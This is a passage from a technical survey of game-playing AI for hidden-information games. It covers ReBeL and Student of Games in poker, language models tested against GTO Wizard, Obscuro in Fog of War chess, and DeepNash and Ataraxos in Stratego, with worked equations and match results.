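4. Pick one of the CFR rounds at random, follow its policies to the edge of the tree, and repeat from there until the hand ends.

A second network can provide starting policies for CFR, much as p guides AlphaZero's search. In a game with no hidden information, ReBeL is similar to AlphaZero except for the type of search.

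Brown and colleagues tested ReBeL in a shortened form of hold'em, where they could calculate exploitability. ReBeL was about as exploitable as a strategy produced by 125 rounds of CFR over the full game, which is at the low end of the 100 to 1,000 rounds that top poker programs typically use. Self-play mattered a great deal, since a network trained on random beliefs instead learned nothing useful.

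In real play the opponent doesn't announce a policy, so ReBeL has to assume one. It runs the training procedure again, stops CFR at a random round and assumes that both players follow that round's policies. In the bluffing game, a player 2 who stops at round 3 of the table always calls, and one who stops at a later round may always fold. Over many hands, the random stops produce the average calling rate, which is close to equilibrium. The opponent can't exploit the individual choices without knowing which round came up. Brown and colleagues prove that this makes play safe without the extra choice at the start of each subgame, provided the value network is accurate.

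At heads-up no-limit hold'em, ReBeL beat Dong Kim by 16.5 big blinds per 100 hands over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 6.9. That uncertainty is too large to rank it above Libratus, which did better against a shared opponent, the 2016 champion program BabyTartanian8. Libratus beat that program by 6.3 big blinds per 100 hands and ReBeL beat it by 0.9. ReBeL's advantage is that it used much less poker knowledge, though its designers still limited it to nine or fewer bet sizes while searching. It averaged less than two seconds a hand. The researchers released their code for Liar's Dice but kept the poker code private because people could use it to cheat.

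### Student of Games: one program for chess and poker

Brown and colleagues tested ReBeL only on poker and Liar's Dice. Student of Games, which Schmid and colleagues developed mostly at DeepMind, uses one algorithm to play chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard. In Scotland Yard, a board game, detectives hunt a fugitive whose location is usually hidden.

ReBeL's search tree has a fixed depth, which doesn't suit chess, where a few lines need much deeper search than the rest. Student of Games grows its tree during the search by alternating between two phases. In the first, it runs CFR over the current tree and uses the network to evaluate positions at the edge. In the second, it draws a hidden state from the current beliefs and follows a path down the tree to a new position. It chooses the path by giving equal weight to AlphaZero's selection formula and CFR's average policy. When the path leaves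 the tree, the program adds only the most promising new move in chess or Go. In games with hidden information it adds every move, because the best policy may need to mix several.

Training also combines the two traditions. The program plays against itself and trains its policy output on the results of its searches. It trains its value output partly on the final results of games. It also returns to some of the belief states that the network evaluated during search, solves them with a new search, and trains on the resulting values. It uses safe subgame solving in both training and play.

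Schmid and colleagues prove a limit on how exploitable the resulting play can be:

(5D + 2) · (F·ε + N·U·√(A/T))

D is the number of times the program searches again during a game, F is the number of positions at the edge of the tree, and ε is the error of the value network. N is the number of information sets inside the tree, U is the largest difference in value between two policies, A is the largest number of moves, and T is the number of CFR rounds. More search shrinks the second term but not the first, so a poor network restricts how far search can reduce exploitability. The limit grows only in proportion to the length of the game. In a small poker game and on a small Scotland Yard map, where exploitability could be measured exactly, it fell with more training and more search.

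The full-size games gave mixed results. The first four rows of the table are in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%.

| Game | Opponent | Result for Student of Games |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | AlphaZero, both with 60,000 simulations | 172 points lower |
| Chess | Stockfish 8, four threads, one second a move | 38 points higher |
| Go | AlphaZero, both with 16,000 simulations | 1,169 points lower |
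| Go | Pachi, 100,000 simulations | 1,101 points higher |
| Heads-up no-limit hold'em | Slumbot | Won 0.7 big blinds per 100 |
| Scotland Yard | PimBot, 10 million simulations | Won 55% of games |

The researchers retrained AlphaZero with its original settings and gave Student of Games similar computing power. In chess, the gap between them at 60,000 simulations gives Student of Games an expected score of about 27% against AlphaZero. In Go, Student of Games won 2 of 400 games against a version of AlphaZero that used half as many simulations. Student of Games was still far stronger than the older Go program Pachi, and Schmid and colleagues put it at the level of a top amateur or possibly a professional.

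The Student of Games paper suggests that the difference comes from the search. AlphaZero updates one path through its tree in each simulation, while every CFR round goes through the whole tree. Because the tree keeps growing, the total running time rises with the square of the number of rounds. Student of Games also starts each search from scratch, whereas AlphaZero keeps its statistics from the previous move.

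In poker too, the more general program won by less than the specialised one. ReBeL beat Slumbot by 4.5 big blinds per 100 hands, while Supremus, a specialised descendant of DeepStack, beat Slumbot by 17.6. But Student of Games won 43 per 100 against a program designed to exploit poker agents, which had beaten an earlier version of Slumbot. That program looks for weaknesses using simple poker rules, so beating it doesn't show that Student of Games is hard to exploit.

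The strongest evidence for the method comes from Scotland Yard, where Student of Games used 400 simulations a move and PimBot used 10 million. PimBot, which searches by determinization, did no better with 10 million simulations than with one million. This could be because more samples don't remove faults such as strategy fusion, or because PimBot's hand-written evaluation had reached its limit.

### The number of possible hands

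Both ReBeL and Student of Games have to list every private state a player could be in. A Texas hold'em player has two cards out of 52, which makes 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 possible hands. The network therefore takes 1,326 probabilities for each player and returns the same number of values, which is practical on ordinary hardware. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways. No computer could store a list that long or update it in every round of CFR.

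These algorithms need such a list, although good play doesn't always require one. Brown and colleagues name Recon Chess, a form of chess with hidden pieces, as a game ReBeL can't handle because the players have so little knowledge in common. Schmid and colleagues suggest training a model to sample possible states instead of listing them all. The theorem on exploitability doesn't cover sampling, because it assumes that the search includes every information set.

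### Poker in 2025 and 2026

A commercial program is now the standard opponent for heads-up no-limit hold'em. It belongs to GTO Wizard, which sells poker training tools, and combines self-play with equilibrium search during play. In 2022, it beat Slumbot by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. Provost and colleagues, who work for the company, opened the program to outside researchers in March 2026. They also adjust each result for luck, which cuts the number of hands needed for a reliable result by a factor of ten.

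Researchers also continue to work on policies that play without search. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026), the agent kept improving against its own earlier versions late in training, but its results against Slumbot hardly changed. As the circling in the bluffing game would suggest, a poker agent can improve in self-play without improving against outside opponents.

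General language models have improved quickly at poker without training specific to it. Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard. The models had no tools and received a text description of each hand. The table also includes results from Li and colleagues, who tested newer models against the same opponent in May 2026.

| Player | Big blinds per 100 against GTO Wizard |
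|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill | −5.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 |
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 |
| Slumbot (2022 match) | −19.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 |
| Folding whenever checking is impossible | −64.6 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |

GPT-4 would have done better by folding. Less than three years later, GPT-5.3 lost slightly less than Slumbot, a former champion program. Some of GPT-5.3's remaining losses came from misreading the suits of its own cards, which it did about 2% of the time. It also reraised before the first shared cards only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could work out what it held.

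PokerSkill reduces these errors with a program that describes the situation to the language model and retrieves advice from a library written by expert players. The library covers about 60 betting patterns and 23 classes of hand. The system runs no solver during play, but the experts had studied solver output for years, and their tables for the opening bets give equilibrium frequencies. The language model therefore receives much of what CFR calculates indirectly, through the library, although Li and colleagues describe the system as working without training or solvers.

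These scores probably overstate how well the language models play. GTO Wizard plays close to equilibrium and doesn't adapt, so it punishes moves that lose chips outright but not moves made with the wrong frequency. For example, it would not punish a player 2 who always folds in the bluffing game. Provost and colleagues found that language models mix their moves too little. They think the models are probably highly exploitable, but did not measure this.

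Google DeepMind and Kaggle instead have language models play each other. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran 900,000 hands among ten models, playing every deal twice with the seats swapped to reduce the effect of luck. The models saw both hands after each deal and kept a record of up to 100 hands, which let them adapt to an opponent. Only GPT-5.2 beat every other model, winning 57% to 76% of its matches against each. The nine-model tournament reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* had only about 3,800 hands per model, too few for a reliable ranking.

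*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6 Astra first at poker in its November 2026 ratings, with 439 Elo points, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 417, GPT-5.5 with 412 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 379. The 60-point gap between first and fourth gives GPT-6 Astra an expected score of about 59% against Claude Fable 5.1. The ratings compare language models only with one another, so they don't show how much GPT-6 Astra would lose to a program like GTO Wizard.

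## Fog of War chess: chess with the opponent's pieces out of sight

Fog of War chess, or dark chess, uses the board and pieces of ordinary chess but hides most of the opponent's pieces. This makes it the closest thing to a controlled test of how hidden information affects a chess program. Jens Bæk Nielsen and Torben Osted invented the game in 1989, and by April 2025 it had about 19,000 active players on chess.com.

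After every move, each player sees their own pieces and every square those pieces could legally move to, including any enemy pieces they could capture. If an enemy piece blocks a pawn, the player learns that something is in the way but not what it is. A player wins by capturing the opponent's king. There is no check or checkmate, so players get no warning when their king is under attack and may legally move it into danger.

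These rules also change some endgames. In ordinary chess, a king and rook can always force a win against a lone king. Stannat (2026), in *Fog of War Chess*, proved that they cannot always do so under fog of war, though a king and queen or a king and two rooks can.

### An attack that Black can't see

White opens by moving a pawn from c2 to c4, and Black moves a pawn from d7 to d5. White's queen can now go to a4, where an open diagonal leads to Black's king. In ordinary chess this is a check that Black easily blocks. In the fog, Black can't see the queen on a4, and unless Black happens to block the diagonal, White takes the king and wins on the third move.

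Suppose Black plays safe and blocks the diagonal with a pawn on c6. White's pawn then captures on d5, and Black wants to recapture. White's second move was either queen to a4 or knight to c3, and Black doesn't know which. Recapturing with the pawn is safe if White moved the knight, but if White moved the queen, it reopens the diagonal and loses the king. Recapturing with Black's queen is safe if White moved the queen, but loses Black's queen if the knight is on c3.

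In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2026) estimate that White gains almost a pawn on average by usually moving the knight and occasionally the queen. White has to mix the two because if Black could predict the move, Black would know which capture was safe.

Randomizing one's play matters even more in Fog of War chess than in poker. A poker player's cards stay hidden even from an opponent who knows the player's policy. Fog of War chess has no deal, and both players know the starting position, so an opponent who could predict every move would know where all the pieces were. That opponent would in effect be playing ordinary chess against someone who couldn't see the board.

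### Why poker's search does not fit

Poker programs search from a public belief state, which requires a manageable list of private hands. In heads-up hold'em every bet is public, and there are only about 1.6 million ways to deal two cards to each player. In Fog of War chess, players share very few observations, and neither knows exactly what the other can see.

A fact is common knowledge if both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on. To search as poker programs do, a program would have to find every position that common knowledge doesn't rule out. It would start with the positions White thinks possible, add those that Black would think possible in each of them, then those that White would think possible in each of those, and continue until no new positions appeared.

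This list soon includes positions that neither player could mistake for the real one. Suppose that after two moves each, White has brought out both knights and Black has advanced two pawns. In another possible game, White has moved a knight and a pawn, and Black's queen is already on h4. Zhang and Sandholm found that nine "I think that you think" steps connect the two positions, so a search from one would have to include the other.

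They also worked out how large the list can get. Suppose each side's eight pawns have advanced until they block one another, and both players have then rearranged their other pieces on the three ranks behind. Each side has 12 squares for each of its two bishops, which stay on opposite colours, and 22 squares left for the other six pieces:

12 × 12 × (22 × 21 × 20 × 19 × 18 × 17) / 4 ≈ 2 × 10⁹

Dividing by 4 avoids counting a position again when two identical knights or rooks are swapped. A player who sees none of the enemy pieces therefore faces about two billion possible positions. Because neither side's arrangement is common knowledge, a poker-style search would have to consider the square of that number, about 4 × 10¹⁸. Real games rarely come close to these numbers, because players try to see as much as they can. In test games the average player faced only about 17,000 possible positions,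 few enough for a computer to list.

### Cutting off the chain

Zhang and Sandholm, in *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, proposed a way round this problem in 2021. Their method, knowledge-limited subgame solving, stops the chain early. If the program is playing White, the version in their later program, Obscuro, keeps two groups of positions:

1. the positions that White can't rule out;
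2. the positions that Black couldn't rule out if one of the first group were real.

The second group includes positions White knows are not the real one. They still matter because Black has to allow for them, which makes bluffing possible. In one of Obscuro's games, White's bishop captured on a square that Black defended. A queen on d1 would have protected the bishop, and Black couldn't see that White's queen was somewhere else. Black therefore couldn't take the bishop without risking a queen.

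Cutting the chain gives up the guarantee that safe subgame solving provides in poker. Zhang and Sandholm use a guessing game to show how this can go wrong. Only the first player sees a number from 1 to 100. Both players then choose heads or tails, and the opponent wins if the choices match. Suppose the first player's policy is to choose heads 52% of the time whatever the number, which is close to the ideal 50%. The 2021 method re-solves the policy for the current number and leaves it unchanged for the other 99. The best way to offset their small bias toward heads is to choose tails every time. But the method does this for whichever number comes up, so the first player always chooses tails and the opponent can win every game.

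Obscuro's version would avoid this particular mistake. The opponent can't tell the numbers apart, so all 100 cases belong to the second group, and Obscuro re-solves the player's policy in both groups together. It still has no general guarantee of safety, and the evidence that the method is usually safe comes from small games where exploitability can be measured. The 2021 method reduced exploitability in all nine practical test games, including versions of poker and Liar's Dice, but increased it in a toy guessing game. In those tests it was improving a policy for the whole game, which Obscuro doesn't have.

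### How Obscuro chooses a move

Before each move, Obscuro does the following:

1. It lists every position that fits what it has seen.
2. It keeps the relevant part of its search tree from the previous move. If this contains fewer than 256 of the positions on the list, it adds others at random to reach 256. In the added positions, it assumes that the opponent can see the whole board.
3. It runs a fast form of CFR over the tree to approximate an equilibrium.
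4. It picks a position at the edge of the tree, adds every position one move further on, and uses Stockfish 14 to evaluate them.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until time runs out, then chooses a move from the resulting policy.

Like determinization, this method samples the hidden facts, but it solves the samples together and uses the same policy in positions a player can't tell apart. The idea of growing the tree during the search comes from Student of Games, where both players explore unusual moves as the tree grows. In Obscuro, only one player explores at a time, and the other follows the current policy. With five seconds a move, the tree reached an average of about 1.07 million positions and extended nearly 11 single moves ahead.

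Stockfish evaluates each position as if both players could see the whole board. Its evaluations therefore ignore any advantage from hidden information beyond the end of the search tree. They can also be wrong in endgames such as king and rook against king, which counts as a certain win in ordinary chess.

Good play has to be random, but Obscuro limits its randomness because its search has only a few seconds. Some low-probability moves are in its policy only because CFR hasn't converged yet. Obscuro therefore chooses randomly among at most three moves, and only when it estimates that its policy is safe. Otherwise it plays the most probable move.

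### Matches against programs and people

The 2021 program was the first strong player of Fog of War chess, but it lost 9–1 to Luis Chan, then the top-rated player on chess.com's list for fast games. It often gained an advantage early and lost it in the endgame by playing too pessimistically. The table gives Obscuro's results against that program, people, and versions of itself with one component changed.

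| Opponent | Games | Wins, draws, losses | Obscuro's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 program | 1,000 | 834, 33, 133 | 85.1% |
| Players rated 1450 to 2006 | 100 | 97, 0, 3 | 97% |
| Top-ranked player, rated 2318 | 20 | 16, 0, 4 | 80% |
| Obscuro with unrestricted mixing | 1,000 | 662, 79, 259 | 70.2% |
| Obscuro without re-solving in the second group | 1,000 | 532, 96, 372 | 58.0% |
| Obscuro with a simple evaluation | 1,000 | 787, 63, 150 | 81.9% |

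Each player in the human matches had three minutes plus two seconds a move, the most popular setting on chess.com. Obscuro ran on a desktop computer with a six-core processor, far less hardware than most earlier superhuman search programs used. Zhang and Sandholm left out 17 further games against the lower-rated players because of disconnections, early departures or deliberate losses.

The match against the top player took place over two days, which gave the player a night to study the first ten games. Obscuro's score of 16 out of 20 is good evidence that it was the stronger player, but 20 games are too few to show by how much. Its true winning rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The matches also didn't measure how exploitable Obscuro is, and they tested only fast play, since people rarely play this variant slowly.

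More thinking time helped Obscuro, but with diminishing returns. In matches between copies of the program, a copy given 1/8 of a second a move scored 56.4% against one given 1/16, while a copy given 16 seconds scored 52.3% against one given 8.

### How much comes from learning

Obscuro takes its evaluation from Stockfish 14, which has a neural network trained for ordinary chess. According to Stockfish's release announcement, the training data combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero with billions evaluated by Stockfish. Leela follows AlphaZero's design, so self-play in ordinary chess contributed indirectly to Obscuro, but Obscuro did not learn Fog of War chess by self-play.

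Obscuro's learned evaluation contributes roughly as much to its strength as its improvements in search. The 2021 program also used a Stockfish evaluation, from the previous version, so Obscuro's 85.1% score against it, equivalent to about 300 Elo points, mostly reflects better search. Zhang and Sandholm also replaced the Stockfish network in Obscuro with a simple formula that counts each side's pieces and visible squares. Full Obscuro scored 81.9% against this version, a difference of about 260 points. Even with the simple formula, Obscuro scored 55% against the 2021 program over 10,000 games.

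Self-play has since produced a strong player that doesn't search. Fan and Farina (2026), in *Field-Time Transformers*, trained a network that tracks what the player has seen on each of the 64 squares over time. The network first imitated a chess policy that could see the whole board, then learned from about 21 billion steps of self-play in the fog. During play, it runs once per move.

*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) introduces the training method, a variant of PPO designed for games where good policies stay random. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if they match. If the opponent picks each half the time, heads and tails are equally good for the first player. But in any single game, the first player's choice looks good or bad depending on what the opponent chose. Standard PPO lets some of this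 luck affect its estimate of how good the choice was. The new method uses a second network to estimate the value of each possible reply, then averages over the replies. The second network sees the whole board, but only during training.

Zhang and Sandholm haven't released Obscuro's code, so Fan and Farina rebuilt its search from the published description. Their network scored 59.6% against the rebuilt search with a tree of one million positions, about the size Obscuro reaches in five seconds. It scored 55.7% when the search had three million positions and 87.4% when it had one thousand. The network's score against the million-position search rose from 44.1% after 10,000 rounds of self-play to 50.4% after 20,000 and 58.7% after 30,000. The gain from the last 10,000 rounds was within the margin of error.

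The rebuilt search may be weaker or stronger than the original. In games against itself, it faced an average of 135,000 possible positions, nearly eight times as many as in Obscuro's games, and 26% of games were draws, compared with 16% of Obscuro's. Fan and Farina report no matches against people. Their results still show that self-play can produce a strong policy for this game, though the network began with knowledge from ordinary chess and it isn't clear how much that helped. Neither program combines search and self-play as AlphaZero does.

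Zhang and Sandholm say that two of Obscuro's shortcuts won't work directly in more complex games. Obscuro borrows its evaluation from ordinary chess, which is possible only because Fog of War chess is so similar, and it keeps every possible position in memory. Storing every position can fail even in Fog of War chess, where 49 of the 7,168 games in Fan and Farina's matches had no result because the rebuilt search's list passed a billion positions. For harder games, Zhang and Sandholm suggest learning the evaluation through reinforcement learning and using a model of the opponent to choose which positions to sample.

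## Stratego: self-play with nearly all pieces hidden

In Stratego, two players each try to capture the other's flag on a 10-by-10 board. Each player arranges 40 pieces on the four nearest rows, and the opponent can see where the pieces stand but not what they are. Players take turns moving one piece, usually by one square. Moving onto an enemy piece starts a battle, which reveals both pieces, and the lower rank leaves the board. The Marshal has the highest rank, 10, but loses to a Spy that attacks it. Bombs never move and defeat every attacker except a Miner, so players often put them around the flag.

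In Fog of War chess, the average player faced about 17,000 possible positions, and Obscuro could list them all. A Stratego player faces more than 10³³ at the first move, and many pieces stay hidden for hundreds of moves. Because of this, DeepMind gave up search in 2022. University researchers brought it back in 2025, using a method that doesn't need a list of positions.

### DeepNash: learning without search

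*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned through self-play both to arrange its pieces and to move them. Its network takes in the player's own pieces, what the player knows about the opponent's, and the last 40 moves. It outputs a probability for each possible move, and DeepNash picks one at random according to those probabilities. DeepNash has no belief model and never looks ahead, so its strength depends entirely on self-play reaching a good mixed strategy.

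Ordinary self-play tends to circle around such a strategy, as in the two-card bluffing game. DeepNash uses regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD) to stop the circling. It starts with an arbitrary reference policy for each player and repeats three steps:

1. Change the rewards, so that a player pays a penalty for choosing a move more often than the reference policy does. The opponent receives whatever the player pays.
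2. Train in this changed game until the policies settle.
3. Make the settled policies the new reference policies.

If player 1 chooses move a and player 2 chooses move a′, player 1's changed reward is

r − k · log(π₁(a) / ref₁(a)) + k · log(π₂(a′) / ref₂(a′))

where r is the normal reward, π₁ and π₂ are the current policies, ref₁ and ref₂ are the reference policies, and k sets the size of the penalty. Player 2's reward is the same amount with the opposite sign, so the game is still zero-sum. In step 2, the probability of each move grows or shrinks in proportion to how much better or worse it does than the player's average. The penalty damps the circling, and in the exact version of the method the policies always settle.

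Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies. Each player chooses heads or tails, and player 1 wins if the choices match, with one point at stake. Both reference policies start at 99.9% heads, with k = 0.2. In the first round, play settles with player 1 choosing heads 89.6% of the time and player 2 26.3% of the time. This isn't an equilibrium, because the reference policies were so lopsided. The second round applies the same formulas with these results as the new reference, and play settles at about 47% and 39%. Further rounds approach the equilibrium, where both players choose heads half the time.

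The convergence proof covers small games where the program can calculate everything exactly. In Stratego, DeepNash trains a neural network on sampled games and changes the reference policy after a fixed number of steps, whether or not training has settled. The network also gives even terrible legal moves some probability, so DeepNash removes the least likely moves and filters out some obvious mistakes during play.

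DeepNash learned to bluff. In one game it chased an enemy piece of rank 8 with a low-ranked Scout. The opponent apparently mistook the Scout for the Marshal, brought up the Spy to ambush it, and lost the Spy. In another game DeepNash had lost pieces of rank 7 and 8, but it had found most of the opponent's strongest pieces while keeping its own hidden. Its chance of winning was about 70% according to its value output, and it won.

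### Doubts about DeepNash's record

*Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) said that Stratego had "now been mastered." In April 2022, the paper's program, DeepNash, played 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online Stratego site, and won 42. That put it third in both the site's 2022 and all-time rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight older programs.

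Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, give several reasons to doubt this. Most players had left Gravon by 2022, and its final ranking for that year lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents were far from the best in the world. They also didn't know they were playing a program or that its policy was fixed, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly.

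Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, Ataraxos, so they have an interest in the comparison, but DeepNash's later results support their assessment. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games against attendees and lost 9. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met, including Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. DeepNash was a strong player and a large advance on earlier programs, but it had not overtaken the best human players.

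### Damping the cycle with a magnet

Ataraxos also trains by self-play with a reference policy, but it uses a simpler method called magnetic mirror descent. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, define its update as the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(a) · q(a) − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, π_t)

Here q(a) is the estimated value of move a, π_t is the current policy, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The fixed reference policy ρ is called the magnet. A larger α strengthens the pull towards the magnet, and a larger η allows a bigger step away from the current policy. The solution is

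π_next(a) ∝ [π_t(a) · ρ(a)^(αη) · e^(η·q(a))]^(1/(1+αη))

where ∝ means that the program scales the results to add up to 1.

The bluffing game shows what the magnet does. Player 1 bluffs with probability b and player 2 calls with probability c, and the equilibrium is b = 1/3, c = 2/3. With the values from the CFR table, bluffing beats giving up by 2 − 3c, and calling beats folding by 3b − 1. If the magnet gives both moves equal probability, the update multiplies the odds of bluffing, b/(1 − b), by e^(η(2 − 3c)) and raises the result to the power 1/(1 + αη).

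The calculation starts with b = c = 0.1 and α = η = 1. The odds of bluffing are 1 to 9, or 0.111. Bluffing is better by 2 − 0.3 = 1.7, so the odds rise to 0.111 × e^1.7 = 0.608. Applying the magnet then changes the odds to the square root of 0.608, which is 0.78, so b becomes 0.44. The table shows the steps that follow, along with the same calculation without the magnet (α = 0).

| Step | No magnet: b | No magnet: c | Magnet: b | Magnet: c |
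|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

Without the magnet, player 1 learns to bluff almost every time, player 2 learns to call almost every time, and player 1 then gives up bluffing again. With the magnet, the policies settle near b = 0.52 and c = 0.64.

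That is too much bluffing. At b = 0.52, player 1's exploitability is about 0.09 coins a hand. A weaker magnet brings the resting point closer to equilibrium. With α = 0.1, the policies rest at b = 0.36 and c = 0.69, and player 1's exploitability falls to 0.013. With α = 0.01, it is about 0.001.

The step size η has to shrink too. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues prove that the policies converge if η is at most α/L², where L measures how strongly each player's policy affects the other's values. In the bluffing game L is 1, so η should be at most α. With α = 0.1 and η still at 1, each step near the resting point moves the policies about 9% further from it, and the cycling returns. If η is also reduced to 0.1, each step moves them a little under 1% closer. Training can therefore start with a strong magnet and large steps for fast progress, then reduce both together.

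The proof covers a fixed α, and *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that no convergence results are known for magnetic mirror descent when the strength of the magnet's pull changes during training. R-NaD therefore has the stronger theoretical guarantee, although neither proof covers a neural network that learns Stratego from sampled games.

### How Ataraxos trains

Ataraxos uses two networks. The setup network places the 40 pieces one at a time. The move network chooses which piece to move and where, and estimates the chances of a win, a loss and a draw. Sokota and colleagues separated them because the two tasks have little in common and train best with different settings. But the networks depend on each other, since the move network starts from the setup network's arrangements and the results of those games train both.

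The researchers ran about 42,000 rounds of training, each with roughly five million moves. In round n, the strength of the move network's pull towards its magnet is

0.05 / n^0.3

which falls from 0.05 to about 0.002 by the end. The magnet picks one of the movable pieces at random and then one of its legal moves at random. The learning rate, which controls how far the weights move in each update, stays at its maximum for about 2,300 rounds and then falls to a twentieth of that by about round 35,000. PPO's usual limits on changes to the policy also apply.

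The program didn't reach its full strength when the researchers weakened the pull too slowly. If they weakened it too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play lost its randomness. It then had little capacity to learn and was often easy to exploit.

Ataraxos also discards most of its training data. A move's advantage is how much better or worse it turned out than the program predicted. Ataraxos trains the move network only on moves whose estimated advantage, positive or negative, is in the largest quarter by size and at least 0.01. Skipping the rest made each training round about 2.5 times faster. It also made the final program stronger and reduced the number of moves it needed to learn from. Sokota and colleagues don't yet know why. One possibility is that many Stratego moves hardly matter, so they add mostly noise.

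After self-play, the researchers trained a third network, the belief network, to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. It takes the information available to the player and predicts the pieces one by one, taking its earlier predictions into account. Training data is easy to get because the simulator tracks the identity of every piece in a self-play game. Human opponents arrange and move their pieces differently from Ataraxos, so the researchers randomly switched off parts of the network during training, a standard way to help it handle unfamiliar positions.

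### Search as one more training update

Before each move, Ataraxos searches as follows:

1. The belief network samples possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces. The number of samples is about 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves.
2. For every legal move and every sample, the program plays the move and continues for 39 more plies (single moves by either player), with the move network choosing for both sides.
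3. It averages the move network's value estimates at the end of these continuations to get a value q for each legal move.
4. It makes one update to its policy for the current decision and draws its move from the result.

The update has the same form as in training:

π_search(a) ∝ [e^q(a) · ρ(a)^α · π_θ(a)^β]^(1/(α+β))

where π_θ is the trained policy, α = 0.002 is the pull towards the magnet, and β = 0.02 is the pull towards the trained policy. Suppose the trained policy gives move A 80% and move B 20%, and the magnet treats them equally. If the search finds B better by 0.05, on a scale where a loss is −1 and a win is 1, the probability of B rises to 73%. If B is better by only 0.01, it rises to 31%.

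This deals with both problems that AlphaZero's search has in the bluffing game. Ataraxos learns from self-play what the visible position doesn't show, such as how often player 1 bluffs, and stores it in the belief network. When calling and folding are worth the same, the update leaves the trained policy almost unchanged, so a trained calling rate of 67% would become 65%.

Subgame solving in poker takes much more computation at each decision, because it recalculates both players' policies for every possible hand. Ataraxos samples a few arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, considers only the actual arrangement of its own, and changes only the current decision. It assumes that both players will follow the trained policy afterwards. It doesn't calculate an equilibrium for the rest of the game, so it lacks the guarantee that safe subgame solving provides.

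*The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (2023) explains why such a small update can work. A program that runs this search at every decision plays as though it had made one more training update in every position, but it calculates the update only for positions that arise. If another training update would improve the policy, so should the search. In the paper's experiments, this kind of search did better than methods based on public belief states in the card game Hanabi. It also reduced approximate exploitability in small versions of Dark Hex and noughts and crosses with hidden moves.

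More computing time gives better estimates of q, but the search still makes only one update, which should limit the benefit. Sokota and colleagues suggest getting past this limit by combining the search with Obscuro's kind of subgame solving.

They measured each part of the search by playing different versions against a fixed opponent.

| Version | Elo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full search: 1,000 continuations of 40 plies | 2218 | 2177 to 2266 |
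| 1,000 continuations of 10 plies | 2189 | 2165 to 2215 |
| 200 continuations of 40 plies | 2189 | 2164 to 2216 |
| 200 continuations of 10 plies | 2169 | 2153 to 2186 |
| No pull towards the magnet | 2174 | 2138 to 2215 |
| Stronger pull towards the trained policy (0.05) | 2160 | 2124 to 2201 |
| Simple belief model in place of the learned one | 2148 | 2108 to 2188 |
| No search | 2095 | 2091 to 2100 |
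| No pull towards the trained policy | 1733 | 1701 to 1761 |

The full search adds 123 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 67% against the same networks without search. A search with a fifth as many continuations and a quarter of the depth adds 60% as many points and takes 0.26 seconds a move on one graphics processor, compared with 1.26 seconds for the full search.

Without the pull towards the trained policy, the search scores 485 points lower and does much worse than no search. It then plays whatever works best against the move network, including tricks that exploit that network's mistakes and fail against other opponents.

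The simple belief model assumes that the opponent arranged and moved their pieces at random. The learned model scores 70 points higher, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the true difference could be much smaller. Even with the simple model, search probably improves play.

### Fifteen wins and one loss

Sokota and colleagues tested Ataraxos in a 20-game series against Niemeijer, played online over three weeks in 2025. Niemeijer had won four world titles and 15 Dutch championships, and had spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness in one game and use it in the next. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, a public archive of the games, reports that Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who helped develop DeepNash,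 considered this a large handicap for the program.

Ataraxos won 15 games against Niemeijer, lost 1 and drew 4. If the two players were equally strong and the games independent, a result at least this good in the 16 decisive games would happen about once in 3,900 series. The games were not really independent, because Niemeijer was learning as he played, but this learning should have helped him. At the world championship in August 2025, Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

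These results make Ataraxos the first program to beat the best human players at Stratego, but they don't show how exploitable it is. People found ways to beat KataGo when it was already far stronger than any professional. Calculating Ataraxos's exploitability requires finding the best response to its policy, which is infeasible in a game this large. Niemeijer did try to find a weakness, but only over 20 games.

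Players noticed that Ataraxos arranges its pieces less predictably than people do. It often puts strong pieces near the front and the flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend, and it leaves the flag without a full ring of bombs about a third of the time. It also keeps its Scouts longer and stalls more persistently when behind.

Ataraxos cost far less to train than DeepNash.

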